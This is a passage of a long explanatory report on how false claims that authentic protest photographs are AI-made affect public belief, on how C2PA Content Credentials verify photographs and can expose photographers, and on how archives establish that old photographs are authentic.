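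Most of the gain must have another source, and the apology is an obvious candidate, because a politician who apologises for being drunk at work confirms the charge. The average leadership rating was about 4.2 after the lie and 3.0 after the apology, but nobody knows what it would have been after silence. If it would have been 3.8, the lie raised the rating by 0.4 points and the apology lowered it by 0.8. If it would have been 3.0, the lie accounts for the whole 1.2-point difference. The experiment can't distinguish between these cases. Grohmann and colleagues chose the apology because it used to be the customary answer to video proof, and they suggest adding silence in future work.

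### Why the results for video differ

The statement that Phelan and Comey supposedly made appealed to uncertainty, a strategy that failed against video in both American experiments. The results may still be compatible, because a politician who uses this strategy could do no better than one who says nothing and still do much better than one who confesses.

However, the choice of comparison probably doesn't explain the whole difference between the studies. The gap between lying and apologising was about one standard deviation in the German experiment, ten times as large as in Schiff and colleagues' test with text. Their apology seems to have done the politician little harm, since the appeal to uncertainty beat silence by more than it beat the apology, though the two comparisons used different samples. Apologising for an offensive remark may win a politician some credit, while admitting to drunkenness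 bears directly on whether they can lead.

Grohmann and colleagues consider familiarity a partial explanation. Participants in the American experiments found half of the videos somewhat familiar, and repetition may have made those clips harder to deny. A bystander's new photograph would not have that advantage. The German participants had also never heard of the politicians and could not vote for them. They watched the clips in English, which may have made it harder for some of them to tell drunken, slurred speech from an odd recording.

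The dates of the studies also matter. Fakes improved and received more news coverage between 2021 and early 2024, so viewers in 2024 had better reason to take a deepfake claim seriously. By the same reasoning, both sets of results may understate how well such a claim would work in late 2026. Because the studies differ in all these ways at once, nobody can say how much each difference contributed to the results.

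The German sample had only 182 people. The main result is still far too large to be chance, but with a sample this small the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.42 standard deviations or more. It is therefore only weak evidence that the deepfake claim left trust in the media unchanged.

### When someone else makes the accusation

A politician caught on camera has an obvious motive to lie, but accusations against protest photographs often come from people who seem to have none, like the X account that presented itself as a research institute when it attacked the photograph of the crowd in Tehran. In *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, Hameleers and Marquart (2023) tested an accusation closer to this kind. They showed 788 Dutch adults a real video of Frans Timmermans speaking for the European Commission about its climate programme, the Green Deal. Some participants then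 read a bogus fact-check, which said either that the video contained inaccurate claims or that the climate lobby had used AI to make Timmermans say things he never said.

Both the deepfake accusation and the milder one lowered the video's credibility. In a pretest with 108 people, credibility fell from 4.37 to about 3.8 on a seven-point scale. Participants found the deepfake accusation less believable than the milder one, but it lowered the video's credibility just as much. An accusation that people partly doubt may still make them wary of the recording.

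The damage lasted at least three days. The accusation also worked when participants first saw it three days after the video, so a government that responds late may still be able to discredit a recording. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because two groups that had seen identical material in the first round differed significantly from each other.

The effect was larger among people who thought climate change was urgent, the group most inclined to agree with Timmermans. A convincing false fact-check of a protest photograph might likewise reduce belief in the photograph more among a movement's sympathisers than among its opponents, who believed it less to begin with.

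Support for the Green Deal didn't change. This finding may not apply to photographs of repression. People can favour a climate policy whether or not a particular politician praised it on camera, but someone who stops believing a picture of a police beating may have no other reason to want an inquiry.

Both research teams explain their results with communication researcher Timothy Levine's truth-default theory, which holds that people accept what they are told unless something makes them suspect deception. Hameleers and Marquart suggest that the accusation triggers suspicion of the video. Grohmann and colleagues think viewers gave the politician's statement the benefit of the doubt, and that the video was not enough to make them suspect a lie. Either account could explain why viewers believed the accusation, but the theory doesn't predict which they will accept by default when a recording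 and a denial contradict each other. In these experiments the accusation always came after the recording, so the order may explain the results better than the theory does.

Two studies used pictures closer to those that movements depend on. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that false labels on real still images did no clear harm. They also asked participants whether some human-made images had been wrongly labelled. Of those who had seen only correct labels, 48.9% thought so. The question was leading, but the answers suggest that people are suspicious of claims that a picture is fake, as well as of pictures themselves.

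The other study, *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), concerns the war in Sudan, where supporters of one side dismissed real videos of a militia leader as AI-made. Of the 378 survey respondents who had seen such a video, 47.4% distrusted it or were unsure. The survey had no comparison group that hadn't encountered the accusation, so it can't show how much of the doubt the accusation caused. The researchers also analysed comments on a recording from the war that was AI-generated. Only 10.3% of the comments mentioned AI, while 37% expressed distrust of the source. If people treat authentic recordings the same way, an official may gain more by attacking whoever published a picture than by claiming the picture is AI-made.

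### What carries over to photographs of police violence

Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which a government falsely calls an authentic protest photograph AI-made. The existing results are a poor substitute for several reasons, some of which may lead them to overstate the effect of such a claim and others to understate it.

A still photograph may be easier to deny than a video. If videos were hard to deny in 2021 because people thought they were hard to fake, photographs have little of that protection now that a convincing fake costs a few cents. A photograph may still be harder to deny than a text report, but none of these experiments compared the two.

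Calling a real recording fake could also be more convincing when the event it shows is serious. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* describes experiments in which the clip that viewers judged most accurately was a deepfake of Donald Trump resigning before an election. Christopher Lucas, one of the researchers, concluded that fakes become less believable as the events in them become more controversial. Viewers who reason this way about authentic pictures would be quickest to doubt those showing the worst abuses. Partisans in these experiments were also more likely to call real footage fake when it embarrassed their own party, so a government's supporters may dismiss footage that embarrasses it even if nobody tells them it is fake.

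A politician accused of an offensive remark is one person disputing one story, whereas a government that denies a beating may have to contradict the victim, several witnesses and a hospital. None of the experiments gave participants a second recording or a witness, although that kind of evidence did most to settle the disputes over Kahrizak and Gaza.

People who accept a denial may still think badly of the accused. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* reports an experiment with more than 3,000 American and Dutch adults, in which fake videos harmed politicians' reputations even when viewers realised they were fake. A police force might therefore persuade people that a photograph is synthetic and still lose some of their trust. In the German experiment, by contrast, most of the politicians' gain did not come from doubt about the video. Belief in a recording and opinion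 of the person in it can evidently change independently, so a useful experiment has to measure both.

Such an experiment would start with an authentic, unpublished photograph of an officer striking a demonstrator. Participants would see it with one of five official responses: silence, a flat denial that the beating happened, a claim that AI made the picture, an admission, or the AI claim followed by a fact-checker's confirmation that the picture is authentic. Comparing the AI claim with the flat denial would show whether people's knowledge of image generators makes a lie more convincing. Comparing the fact-checked group with the group shown no official response would test whether doubt remains after a correction, especially if the researchers asked again a week later. Half of each group would also see a second photographer's picture of the same scene.

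Researchers should mainly ask participants whether the beating happened, and then whether the photograph is authentic and whether there should be an inquiry. Participants should then judge another authentic photograph that nobody has challenged, to see whether the doubt spreads. A parallel set of groups should see a synthetic picture paired with the same responses, because officials are sometimes right to call a picture fake, and a public that ignored every denial would be easy to fool.

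The researchers would need roughly 700 people in each group, or 3,500 for the five responses to the authentic photograph, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.15 standard deviations, about the size Schiff and colleagues found for text. They would need considerably more people to test whether the second photographer's picture weakens the effect of the denial. They would also need the consent of the demonstrator in the photograph, since they would be telling thousands of strangers that the beating was invented, even if they corrected this at the end.

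## Provenance standards and the people who cannot safely use them

A photographer can answer an accusation of fakery more easily if the picture file contains a trustworthy record of its origin. Content Credentials are the main open standard for such records. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, develops the standard, and its steering committee includes Adobe, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Sony. But a record that persuades strangers that a photograph is real may also help the police find the photographer.

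### From the camera to the reader

Suppose a freelance photographer takes a picture of a police officer hitting a demonstrator, and her camera supports Content Credentials. The camera writes several statements about the file, which C2PA calls assertions. They include the camera model and, depending on her settings, the time and place. The camera also stores a thumbnail of the picture.

Next, the camera computes a hash, a fixed-length number derived from the file's bytes. With SHA-256, one of the methods the standard allows, the hash has 256 binary digits. The same bytes always give the same hash, but changing a single pixel changes about half of the digits, in no predictable pattern. The same happens with text. The hash of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins with d7a8fbb3, but with a full stop added at the end it begins with ef537f25. Making a different picture with the same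 hash is practically impossible.

The camera then signs the assertions and the hash with a private key, which is a secret number. Anyone can use the matching public key to check the signature, but not to produce one. A certificate connects the public key to the camera or its maker, and C2PA keeps a Trust List of the authorities it approves to issue these certificates. If the camera is online, it can also get a signed time-stamp from an outside service. C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the technical specification of May 2025, encourages this because a record without a time-stamp stops being valid once the certificate expires or its issuer revokes it. Finally, the camera embeds the whole record, called a manifest, in the picture file.

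When the photographer crops the picture and blurs the demonstrator's face, the pixels change and the camera's hash no longer matches. If her editing software supports the standard, it lists the crop and the blur in a second manifest, with a new hash and a new signature, and keeps the camera's manifest alongside it. A reader can't recompute the camera's hash, because the original pixels aren't in the file. The software therefore checks the camera's manifest when she opens the picture and stores the result, and readers have to trust that it did this properly.

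The camera's thumbnail may still show the face she blurred. The standard lets software delete a thumbnail from an earlier manifest, but unless she or the software does this, anyone who opens the record can see a small copy of the original picture.

A news agency buys the photograph and adds its own identity with a second certificate. IPTC (2026), the technical standards body of the news industry, maintains a list of verified publishers so that checking tools can recognise their certificates. A reader who opens the published file in one of these tools learns whether the hash matches, whether the signature is valid and whether the certificate comes from an approved authority. If anyone has changed a pixel since publication, the hash won't match. A mismatch alone does not prove bad intent, because messaging apps also change the file when they compress the picture.

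Many websites and apps delete the manifest. If a copy is stored in an online registry, a checking tool may be able to find it with a watermark or a fingerprint. The watermark here is an identifier hidden in the pixels that points to the stored copy. A fingerprint is a short summary of how the picture looks, which the tool compares with the summaries in the registry. Both can survive cropping and screenshots, but both sometimes miss a match or produce a false one, so IPTC recommends storing a thumbnail for comparison.

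A recovered record can't confirm that the picture being viewed is unaltered. Somebody could paint a knife into a demonstrator's hand without destroying the watermark, which would still lead to the authentic record of the original photograph. To catch the change, the reader would have to notice that the stored thumbnail shows no knife.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature shows that a particular device, program or organisation signed a file and that nobody has changed the signed parts since. This would help against many false accusations that a photograph is fake. For example, a signed original of the Delhi crowd photograph could have shown that the picture came from a camera before anybody looked for it in *The Hindu*.

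The signature doesn't show that the scene was unstaged or that the caption is true. A modern camera would have validly signed the staged photograph of Rosa Parks with the reporter Nicholas Chriss behind her. Agencies often write captions in a file's ordinary metadata, which the specification allows the hash to leave out, so someone could change "Athens" to "Paris" there without breaking the signature. The photographer can put a caption inside the signed record, but the specification treats text that a person types as information that the signing device includes but does not attest to.

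Time-stamps help somewhat in detecting old pictures with new captions. A photograph that a trusted service stamped in 2022 can't show a protest in 2026. But a stamp only proves that the signature existed by a certain date. During Iran's internet shutdown in January 2026, a phone without a connection could not have reached a time-stamping service. A stamp obtained when access began to return on January 23 would not have shown whether the picture dated from January 9 or January 22. The phone could have recorded the time from its own clock, but its owner can change that clock.

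A forger can also display a synthetic image on a high-quality monitor and photograph it with a signing camera. The signature will be valid, because the camera did record what was in front of it. Reflections or a visible grid of pixels may reveal the monitor, and a camera that measures distance could detect that the scene is flat. These checks are less useful for a distant crowd, where differences in depth are harder to measure, or after the picture has been shrunk and compressed. So even a camera's signature doesn't quite prove that a picture is a photograph of the event it is said to show.

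A publisher's signature on a photograph is only as reliable as the publisher's checks. If *Der Spiegel* had been signing its pictures when it used one of the manipulated photographs from SalamPix, it would presumably have signed that one too. Readers would have known for certain that the picture came from *Der Spiegel*, and might have trusted it more as a result.

The standard's security is also disputed. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* reports an independent analysis that included the first formal, mathematical study of C2PA's core protocols. It concludes that the system does not meet its own security goals and is unreliable for high-stakes uses, which would surely include a photograph that might send a police officer to prison. IPTC responds to such concerns by saying that later versions fixed the flaws found in early ones, for instance by requiring secure time-stamps, and that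 the underlying cryptography also protects online banking. But a system can use sound cryptography and still have faults in how its parts fit together.

The certificate authorities are another weak point. Hypha's *Who took this photo?* notes that in 2011 hackers broke into one of them, DigiNotar, and obtained false certificates for Google, which enabled surveillance of people in Iran. A government might do the same to a company that certifies cameras, or order it to cooperate.

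### Who signs, who strips and what the law requires

IPTC's guide of July 2026 lists many products that support the standard.

| Company | What it does with Content Credentials |
|---|---|
| Canon, Leica, Nikon, Sony | Sell some high-end cameras that can sign pictures |
| Google | Supports signing on Pixel phones and uses the records to identify camera footage on YouTube |
| Samsung | Adds records to pictures edited with AI on the Galaxy S25 |
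| Adobe, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Add records to AI-generated content |
| France Télévisions | Signs its daily news broadcasts |
| LinkedIn | Shows an icon on pictures with valid records, but strips the record from the displayed copy |
| TikTok | Reads records in uploaded files and labels AI-generated content |

The list isn't exhaustive, but it suggests that a news photographer with a new professional camera can sign her work and most bystanders can't. Samsung's arrangement could even mislead people, since its phone attaches a record only to pictures that AI has edited. Few readers see any of these records. Browsers don't display them without an extension, and a picture saved from LinkedIn no longer has its record.

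Companies also differ in how much choice they give users. *Big Tech's C2PA content credentials standard for fighting deepfakes* (Goldman, 2025) reports that TikTok included its users automatically, while Meta and Adobe generally left the decision to creators.

Small organisations face extra obstacles. Early versions of the standard let software sign on behalf of a person or organisation without belonging to any trust list. Since version 2.0, only hardware and software can sign the main record, and they need a certificate from an authority on the list. In its assessment of potential harms, C2PA accepts that this makes the standard harder for community media to use. It also expects that signing won't work in pirated software, which many activists in poor countries presumably use. A newsroom can add its identity to records made by another party's approved tool, but the certificate costs from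 a few hundred to a few thousand dollars a year. IPTC expects most of the expense to come from fitting the system into the newsroom's routine.

The law has so far concentrated on synthetic images. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer image generators to mark the output so that software can recognise it. The Act's transparency rules came into force at the start of August 2026, according to Marks & Clerk's *When AI transparency tools might endanger human rights*. The accompanying code of practice recommends both signed metadata and a watermark. In the United States, the human rights group WITNESS has been lobbying on similar proposals in California and New York. According to its *Reality Check* page, it supported California's SB 1000 in August while asking for changes. It wants provenance rules to come with protection for personal data.

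European law requires synthetic images to be marked, and it doesn't require protesters to sign real photographs. But companies are using the same standard for both purposes, so a government that wants signed photographs will find much of the technology already in place.

### How a record can expose the photographer

WITNESS's *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk* (July 2026), which about thirty experts reviewed, describes seven scenarios in which provenance records endanger the people who make or check them. The report sorts the dangers into three groups: misuse of laws and regulations, capture of the system's design, and faults in particular products. WITNESS still considers provenance increasingly necessary.

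Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* retells the scenario of a documentary filmmaker whose editing software asked for her name, email address and country when she installed it. By default, the software attaches her account details to every file she exports, and the option to turn this off is in an advanced menu she has never opened. She films managers confronting workers who are organising without official recognition, and sends the clip anonymously to a press freedom group abroad, but the file contains her name.

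The filmmaker is fictional, but real software has behaved in a similar way. In *Lane Provenance*, Bray (2024) found that Adobe's Lightroom wrote "Timothy Bray" into the record of his picture and gave him no way to change it. He still thinks identifying the source is the most important thing the standard can do, because people decide what to believe online largely by whom they trust. A photographer who wants credit and one who fears arrest need opposite defaults, and a company designing software for paying customers is more likely to think of the first.

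In another scenario, a government passes a law against disinformation that requires provenance records, then uses them to trace a reporter who has exposed official wrongdoing. It could do this without modifying the standard. WITNESS points out that a state could make journalists register with a national authority before their work can carry verified credentials, and that nothing in the technology would distinguish this from a legitimate use. It thinks the more likely danger in the near term is a well-meaning regulator who doesn't understand what the records contain. Marks & Clerk mentions a related story in which someone is denied a role because they verified online content that the government considered ideologically out of line.

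The scenario closest to the documentation of state violence concerns a human rights organisation in a war zone. The organisation removes its staff's names from its footage, but the provenance record still identifies the software that signed it. In safer countries, the organisation publishes under its own name using the same software. Anyone who searches the public records can see that the software matches, and so few people in the region use it that the match effectively identifies the organisation.

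WITNESS warns that harmless details can also build up across many pictures. Suppose a photographer in a city of 100,000 people publishes one picture from each of three protests, all signed with the same certificate. Phone records place 5,000 residents at the first protest, 3,000 at the second and 2,000 at the third. If attendance at each protest were independent of the others, only about three people would have been at all three. Committed protesters go to many demonstrations, so the real list would be much longer, but each picture from another protest would shorten it. Without the shared certificate, the police might not know that one person took all three pictures.

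Signing and checking photographs also leaves traces. A time-stamp request can reveal to the service that a device at a particular internet address signed something, and when. Some checking tools contact an outside server, which may log who examined which picture. A student who checks whether a photograph of a massacre is real could be logged without knowing it, and WITNESS complains that the standard requires neither consent nor disclosure for such logging.

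The scenarios are a reasoned warning and don't establish how often police identify people through Content Credentials. None of them describes a documented case, and low adoption would make such cases rare so far. Police can also identify photographers from ordinary metadata, phone records, witnesses and the camera angle. Still, such problems are easiest to fix early in a system's design, and waiting for the first arrest would leave the people in the scenarios at risk.

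### Removing the dangerous parts

C2PA's own harms assessment raises many of the same concerns, including that software may add sensitive information automatically and that states may use the system for surveillance, including through legislation. WITNESS led that assessment too, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem. Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory (2025), in *Embedding Human Rights in Technical Standards*, write that the assessment covers 38 potential harms and that WITNESS held consultations in Nairobi, Bogotá, São Paulo and Bangkok. They also say that much of the resulting advice, including on how to give creators control over their personal information, isn't binding on companies.

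The main technical safeguard is redaction. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Redaction* page for software developers explains how a program can remove location or identity from an earlier manifest. The program replaces this information with zeros, records that something is missing and can add a reason, such as the presence of personal information. A later reader can then tell that the removal was deliberate. C2PA's explainer describes a case very close to the photographer's, in which a human rights defender films police violence at a protest and an organisation removes information about the defender before using the footage.

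Redaction has strict limits, though. Software can't remove the list of edits or the hashes, because a forger could then hide what happened to the picture. Redacting a statement in a manifest requires somebody to make and sign a new manifest. Even after the name is removed, the original signature still comes with a certificate that its issuer can recognise.

Methods for recovering records that platforms carelessly strip from pictures can also expose a photographer who removed the record on purpose. If a registry still has a copy of the earlier manifest, a watermark or fingerprint may lead to the version with her name in it. C2PA's harms assessment acknowledges this risk. A vulnerable photographer needs to know before publishing whether anyone else has a copy of the record.

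IPTC says that many tools don't yet handle redaction well, and for now recommends a simpler method called "clean slate stamping". The publisher deletes the whole record and signs the picture again with only the information it is willing to vouch for. This protects the photographer much better, but readers can no longer trace the picture back to a camera and have to trust the publisher, as newspaper readers did in 1963. The publisher can keep the signed original privately and show it to an independent expert if somebody disputes the picture, though a court might then demand the original or a burglar might steal it.

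The consultant Paul Reinitz, quoted by IPTC, says "You can't have both complete anonymity and verified authenticity." Newer cryptography makes this less certain. *Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) compares several ways of signing without revealing who signed. The simplest one in use is to take a new certificate for each picture, as Google does on the Pixel 10. Nobody can then tell from the certificates that two pictures came from the same phone, so the comparison of the three protests would fail. But Paquin notes that the issuer can still recognise each certificate.

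A zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone verify that a statement is true without learning why, could protect the photographer from the issuer too. It could show that the signer of a photograph held a valid certificate from a trusted authority and that nobody had altered the file, while hiding which certificate it was. An agency could confirm that one of its photographers took a picture but be unable to tell a court which photographer. Paquin has built a working prototype, but existing verification tools can't read its anonymised records without modification.

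Reinitz is still partly right, because someone has to decide who may hold a certificate and usually needs to know the holders' identities to do so. The protection also depends on the size of the group. If an agency has two photographers in Shiraz, proving that one of them took the picture does little to hide which one did. Proving only that some recent phone took it would hide the photographer among millions of people and still rebut the accusation that a computer made the picture.

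WITNESS doesn't think better cryptography will be enough. Its report proposes setting red lines and rules for governing the system now, before people are harmed. Jacobo Castellanos, its lead author, calls new forms of governance possibly "the most impactful lever we have" and the one that gets the least attention. C2PA already has a way to enforce such rules, because products must pass its conformance programme before they can sign with a trusted certificate. It could refuse any product that adds a name by default. That would have saved the filmmaker in the scenario, but it would not help a reporter whose government requires the name by law.

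### Apps built for witnesses

Some apps are designed for people who document abuses. WITNESS has worked since 2012 with the Guardian Project, a group that develops privacy software, on tools such as ProofMode. ProofMode computes a hash of a photograph, signs it with a key on the phone and gathers supporting details such as the time, the location and nearby networks. The user can send this evidence with the picture or withhold it, which suits someone who wants to share it with a trusted lawyer but not the public.

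A key created on the phone is weaker evidence than a certificate from a camera maker, because a forger can create such a key too. Paquin explains that these self-made certificates show only that the signer holds a particular key. They become more useful if a human rights group has met the photographer and knows which key is hers. Location data, such as details of nearby networks, might have helped to establish where the photographs of blood on the pavement in Shiraz were taken, but it might also have led security forces to whoever took them.

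Tella, made by the non-profit Horizontal, is designed more for the risk that someone seizes the phone. It encrypts photographs, stores them outside the phone's ordinary gallery, and can disguise itself as another app, such as a calculator. It can also send files to an organisation's server so that the user can delete them from the phone. For someone who expects a search at a checkpoint, as people in Iran did in January 2026, this is probably more urgent than a signature. Tella can also record details for later verification, so the two apps overlap.

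Neither solves every problem. During an internet shutdown, nobody can send files to a server abroad. A guard who knows about Tella may check whether a phone's calculator is the app in disguise, and having such an app may itself count as evidence of guilt. Someone may sensibly use an ordinary camera app and delete the pictures after passing them to a friend, as many people who know nothing about cryptography will do anyway. Pictures that reach a newsroom this way will be unsigned.

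### Will people distrust unsigned photographs?

IPTC hopes that audiences will, to some extent, come to distrust pictures without a provenance record. It writes that the absence of a record might one day be "signal enough to indicate that content might not be trustworthy". A good argument for this is that anyone can delete a record, so forgers would lose nothing by leaving it out if a missing one never counted against a picture. A clip that supposedly comes from France Télévisions but lacks its signature ought to raise doubts. Pressure from audiences might also persuade platforms to stop stripping records.

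C2PA is more hesitant. Its explainer answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without credentials, then says that nobody should judge a picture on that basis alone. Its harms assessment says more firmly that some creators have legitimate reasons not to use the system and that people shouldn't dismiss their work. But C2PA doesn't control what audiences infer. If nine in ten authentic pictures carried signatures, the credibility formula described earlier could give an unsigned picture a less than even chance of being authentic.

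Paquin compares a possible shift toward photographs with provenance certificates with the web's move from HTTP to encrypted HTTPS. Browsers eventually warned visitors about unencrypted sites, and most people would agree that this made the web safer. But almost any website owner could get a free certificate, and few risked prison by doing so. A protester may have to buy a new phone to get a certificate, and may be safer without one. And no one can upgrade an old photograph the way they can a website.

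A missing provenance record is currently very weak evidence that a picture is fake, because most authentic pictures don't have one by the time a reader sees them. This may change quickly if phone makers turn signing on by default. Jacobo Castellanos argues, in a March 2025 post listed on WITNESS's *C2PA* page, that a significant portion of online content will always lack traceable provenance. That seems right, but the portion could still become small enough that people treat such content as suspicious.

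Platforms could reduce the harm by showing what a valid record establishes and attaching no warning to pictures without one. This wouldn't remove the problem, since people in the labelling experiments also drew conclusions from missing labels, but it would at least keep platforms from calling a frightened witness's photograph doubtful just because it has no record. Phone makers could help more by offering signatures that show a picture came from a camera without identifying the camera's owner, and by making the signatures easy to leave off.

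## How archives establish that a photograph is authentic

For protest photographs taken before cameras could digitally sign images, the evidence of origin is in boxes, ledgers and newspaper files. Archivists were assessing such evidence long before computers could generate images. Much of it is effective against the charge that a photograph is computer-generated, but it is less effective against other doubts, and many movement photographs have very little of it.

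### What surrounds the picture

An archivist usually begins with how a picture came to the archive. Accession records list who gave a collection, when, and what it contained. Together with later notes on loans, repairs and moves, they make up the chain of custody, the record of who held an item, when, and what they did to it. *Pre-Custodial Considerations*, part of a guide to accessioning, recommends documenting a collection before anyone packs or moves it. A snapshot of the binders on a photographer's shelf could help show that nobody added a disputed negative later.

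Archivists can also compare a disputed photograph with the pictures taken just before and after it. Murray and Sternfeld (2026), in *Content Authenticity and Provenance in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, describe a principle dating back at least to the nineteenth century, that the authenticity of records comes from their custody and their documented relationships with one another. A roll of 35mm film typically holds 36 frames in the order the photographer took them, and a contact sheet shows them all at actual size. If the frames on either side of a disputed picture show the same street and the same people a few steps further on, a forger would have had to fake those frames too. Cutting up the strips and filing the best frames by subject destroys this evidence even if every picture is undamaged, so *Advice for custodians of archival resources* rightly insists on keeping the original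 order.

Outsiders can't always check a photograph's authenticity themselves. The Rubenstein Library's *Civil Rights Work Prints*, a catalogue entry at Duke University, lists prints by roll and notes that only a few frames were printed from most rolls. The unprinted frames could do much to confirm that a print is authentic, but the negatives are closed to readers, who would have to rely on the library's staff.

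A negative may be a copy made by photographing a print, rather than the original from the camera. Such a copy shows only that the print existed when it was photographed. Ray Rains, a studio photographer in Arkansas, borrowed or collected thousands of old pictures and made copy negatives of them, according to the University of Central Arkansas' *P29*.

Prints offer physical evidence. Micah Messenheimer of the Library of Congress told DJangi that conservators can check a photograph's chemistry and the age of its paper for anything unusual, and look for colour added later. Press prints often have an agency's stamp and caption on the back, which can give a closer date for the print than for the picture. The Amistad Research Center's *Photograph*, for example, is a catalogue entry that dates a print of the Black students who integrated Central High School in Little Rock, Arkansas, to 1957 and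 transcribes a credit to United Press International. The agency took that name only in 1958, when United Press merged with a competitor, so it most likely made this print in 1958 or later from a 1957 picture. It may have done so for *The Negro Almanac*, a reference book whose photograph collection includes the print.

### General Grant at City Point

The composite of Ulysses S. Grant on horseback shows how archivists use such clues. The Library of Congress' *Solving a Civil War Photograph Mystery* begins with the title on the print, "General Grant at City Point". When Grant made City Point, Virginia, his headquarters in June 1864, he commanded all the Union armies and should have had three stars on his shoulder straps. The rider has one, with no room for two more. His head joins his body at an odd angle, he is too stout, and he sits stiffly for a man known for his ease with horses. The horse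 has white hair around its left hind ankle, which Grant's favourite, Cincinnati, did not. Another of his horses, Egypt, did, but its neck had a different shape and its mane fell the other way.

These oddities don't prove a forgery, since a general might wear an old uniform or borrow a horse. The stronger clues are small scratch marks around the head and the horse's body, and the words "Copyright 1902 by L.C. Handy" on the print. Levin Handy had access to old negatives because his uncle, Mathew Brady, had overseen the making of many Civil War photographs.

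The next step was to find the pictures Handy had used. A catalogue search for "Grant City Point" brought up the source of the head, a portrait of Grant at Cold Harbor, Virginia, from June 1864. Somebody had mislabelled its negative as "Grant at City Point", which may be where Handy got his title. A search for "horseback" led to a portrait of Major General Alexander McCook, which supplied the body and the horse. Searches for tents and soldiers didn't turn up the background, which was found only by browsing. The men who appear to be Grant's troops are Confederate prisoners captured at Fisher's Hill in September 1864.

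The three source pictures proved that the photograph was a montage. Without them, the Library would have had only a strong suspicion, based on the stars and the horse. Its catalogue entry, *General Grant at City Point*, now explains that the picture is a montage and lists the sources. The entry also lists a copy negative of the montage, so the existence of a negative in a national library does not prove that a photograph is authentic.

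The Library's 2008 case study says that Kathryn Blackwell, who solved the mystery, was acting on a researcher's question. She may also have noticed something odd while refiling the print, as a colleague recalled.

### Answering a claim about a photograph from 1957

Suppose an account with many followers posts that Will Counts's famous photograph of Elizabeth Eckford is AI-made. Counts took it for the *Arkansas Democrat* in Little Rock on September 4, 1957, when Eckford, who was 15, and eight other Black students tried to start classes at the all-white Central High School. It shows her in sunglasses, carrying a folder, with a white student named Hazel Bryan screaming behind her.

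Several photographs of Eckford survive, so the checker should first establish which one the accuser means. Annenberg Learner, an education site, gives the date, place and photographer of the famous picture and names the Will Counts Collection at Indiana University Archives as its source. The UALR's *Elizabeth Eckford with Grace Lorch during Little Rock Central High School desegregation* comes from a separate collection, Raymond Preddy's. Another print, by an unknown photographer, appears in the Atlanta University Center Robert W. Woodruff Library's *Elizabeth Eckford Entering Central High School, Little Rock, Arkansas* with the date September 5. Eckford didn't get into the school on September 4, so the title is at best loosely worded, and a hostile reader could use it to cast doubt on the picture. If the famous picture is the one in dispute, the checker should compare the disputed copy with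 Indiana University's, in case somebody has sharpened or colourised it.

Next, the checker looks for a dated publication of the photograph. The Encyclopedia of Arkansas' *Will Counts* reports that his first powerful images of the crisis appeared on September 4, the day of the event. The Indiana Broadcast History Archive's *Will Counts, MS'54* (2011) adds that the Associated Press distributed his pictures and that newspapers across the country ran them on their front pages. Neither account identifies which frame ran on which day, so the checker has to look at the newspapers themselves. A bound volume or microfilm is much better evidence than a screenshot, because an image generator can also fake an old front page. Matching copies in two libraries would be better still. Finding the picture in a newspaper from 1957 proves that AI did not generate it.

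The accuser may then claim instead that somebody doctored the photograph in 1957. Counts used a 35mm Nikon that could take 36 exposures before reloading, while his competitors had to reload their large press cameras after every shot. He should therefore have left a run of frames, and a checker can ask Indiana University whether the strip survives. The university also has his picture of a guardsman stopping four other Black students that day, and the Encyclopedia of Arkansas' *National Guardsman Confronts Students at Central High* names all four. SNAC, a database of archival records, links a Counts picture to the Arkansas state archives as well, in its entry *Elizabeth Eckford and crowd after she was denied entrance to school*. A negative there that was several inches wide would almost certainly be a copy, because his Nikon couldn't have made it.

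The age of a print can also mislead people. LR Culture Vulture's *LR Look Back* (2017) shows a photograph of Eckford that Counts gave to the Arkansas Arts Center Foundation, described as "1957 (printed 1997)". A laboratory that tested the paper would correctly date it to the 1990s, and someone could present that result as proof of forgery. Museum records can help answer such a claim. The accession number of another Counts photograph from the crisis, the George Eastman Museum's *Kicked at Little Rock, Arkansas*, begins with 1978, so some of his Little Rock work was apparently in a museum long before anyone could have generated it with AI.

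Finally, the people in a picture can help confirm that it is authentic. Hazel Bryan, later Massery, had more reason than anyone to call this one fake, but in 1997 she and Eckford took part in a reconciliation that Counts and his wife organised.

A good reply to the accusation would briefly say that newspapers printed the picture in 1957, name one that the checker has seen, and point out any changes in the circulating copy. It shouldn't claim more than this evidence supports. For instance, the photograph can't establish what Bryan was shouting or what happened in the minutes before Counts took it.

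### What an early date leaves open

Early publication is strong evidence that a photograph was not AI-generated, because it doesn't depend on how the picture looks. But it doesn't rule out other kinds of manipulation. Handy copyrighted the Grant composite in 1902, long before image generators existed, yet it shows Grant on a horse he never posed on.

A photograph with an early date may still be staged or falsely captioned, as with the picture of Rosa Parks and a reporter on a bus. Neighbouring frames and a second photographer's pictures of the same scene are good evidence against manipulation. Finding a wrong name or date takes other evidence, such as an assignment book or the account of somebody who was there.

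An early copy can also be weaker evidence than it seems if it only roughly resembles the disputed picture or shares only its caption, as with the synthetic picture of the woman carrying a man in colonial dress. The checker has to match details within the images, such as a fold in a sleeve or a half-hidden face.

### Files that have no negative

Archivists can't test the paper of a protest picture from a phone or look for a stamp on the back, so they rely on fixity, which is proof that a file hasn't changed since they recorded it. When an archive receives a drive with 2,000 photographs of a demonstration, for example, its software computes a hash of each file and stores the hashes separately. If the software computes the hashes again a year later and gets the same values, nobody has altered the files since they arrived.

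Murray and Sternfeld describe a widely used set of recommendations, the NDSA Levels of Digital Preservation, that starts with creating and verifying hashes. More advanced archives check the hashes whenever files move, log the checks and repair damaged files. Repair requires an undamaged copy stored elsewhere. Separate copies also protect against dishonest staff, because someone who can change both a file and its stored hash can hide the change from anyone who checks only that system.

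ARCHANGEL, a British research project that ran from 2017 to 2019, tested a stronger version of this idea. Several institutions kept a shared ledger of hashes and archivists' notes, so that none of them could change a file's recorded history without the others noticing. The method worked on a small collection of videos, but every participating archive would need staff and equipment to maintain it, which most small archives could not provide.

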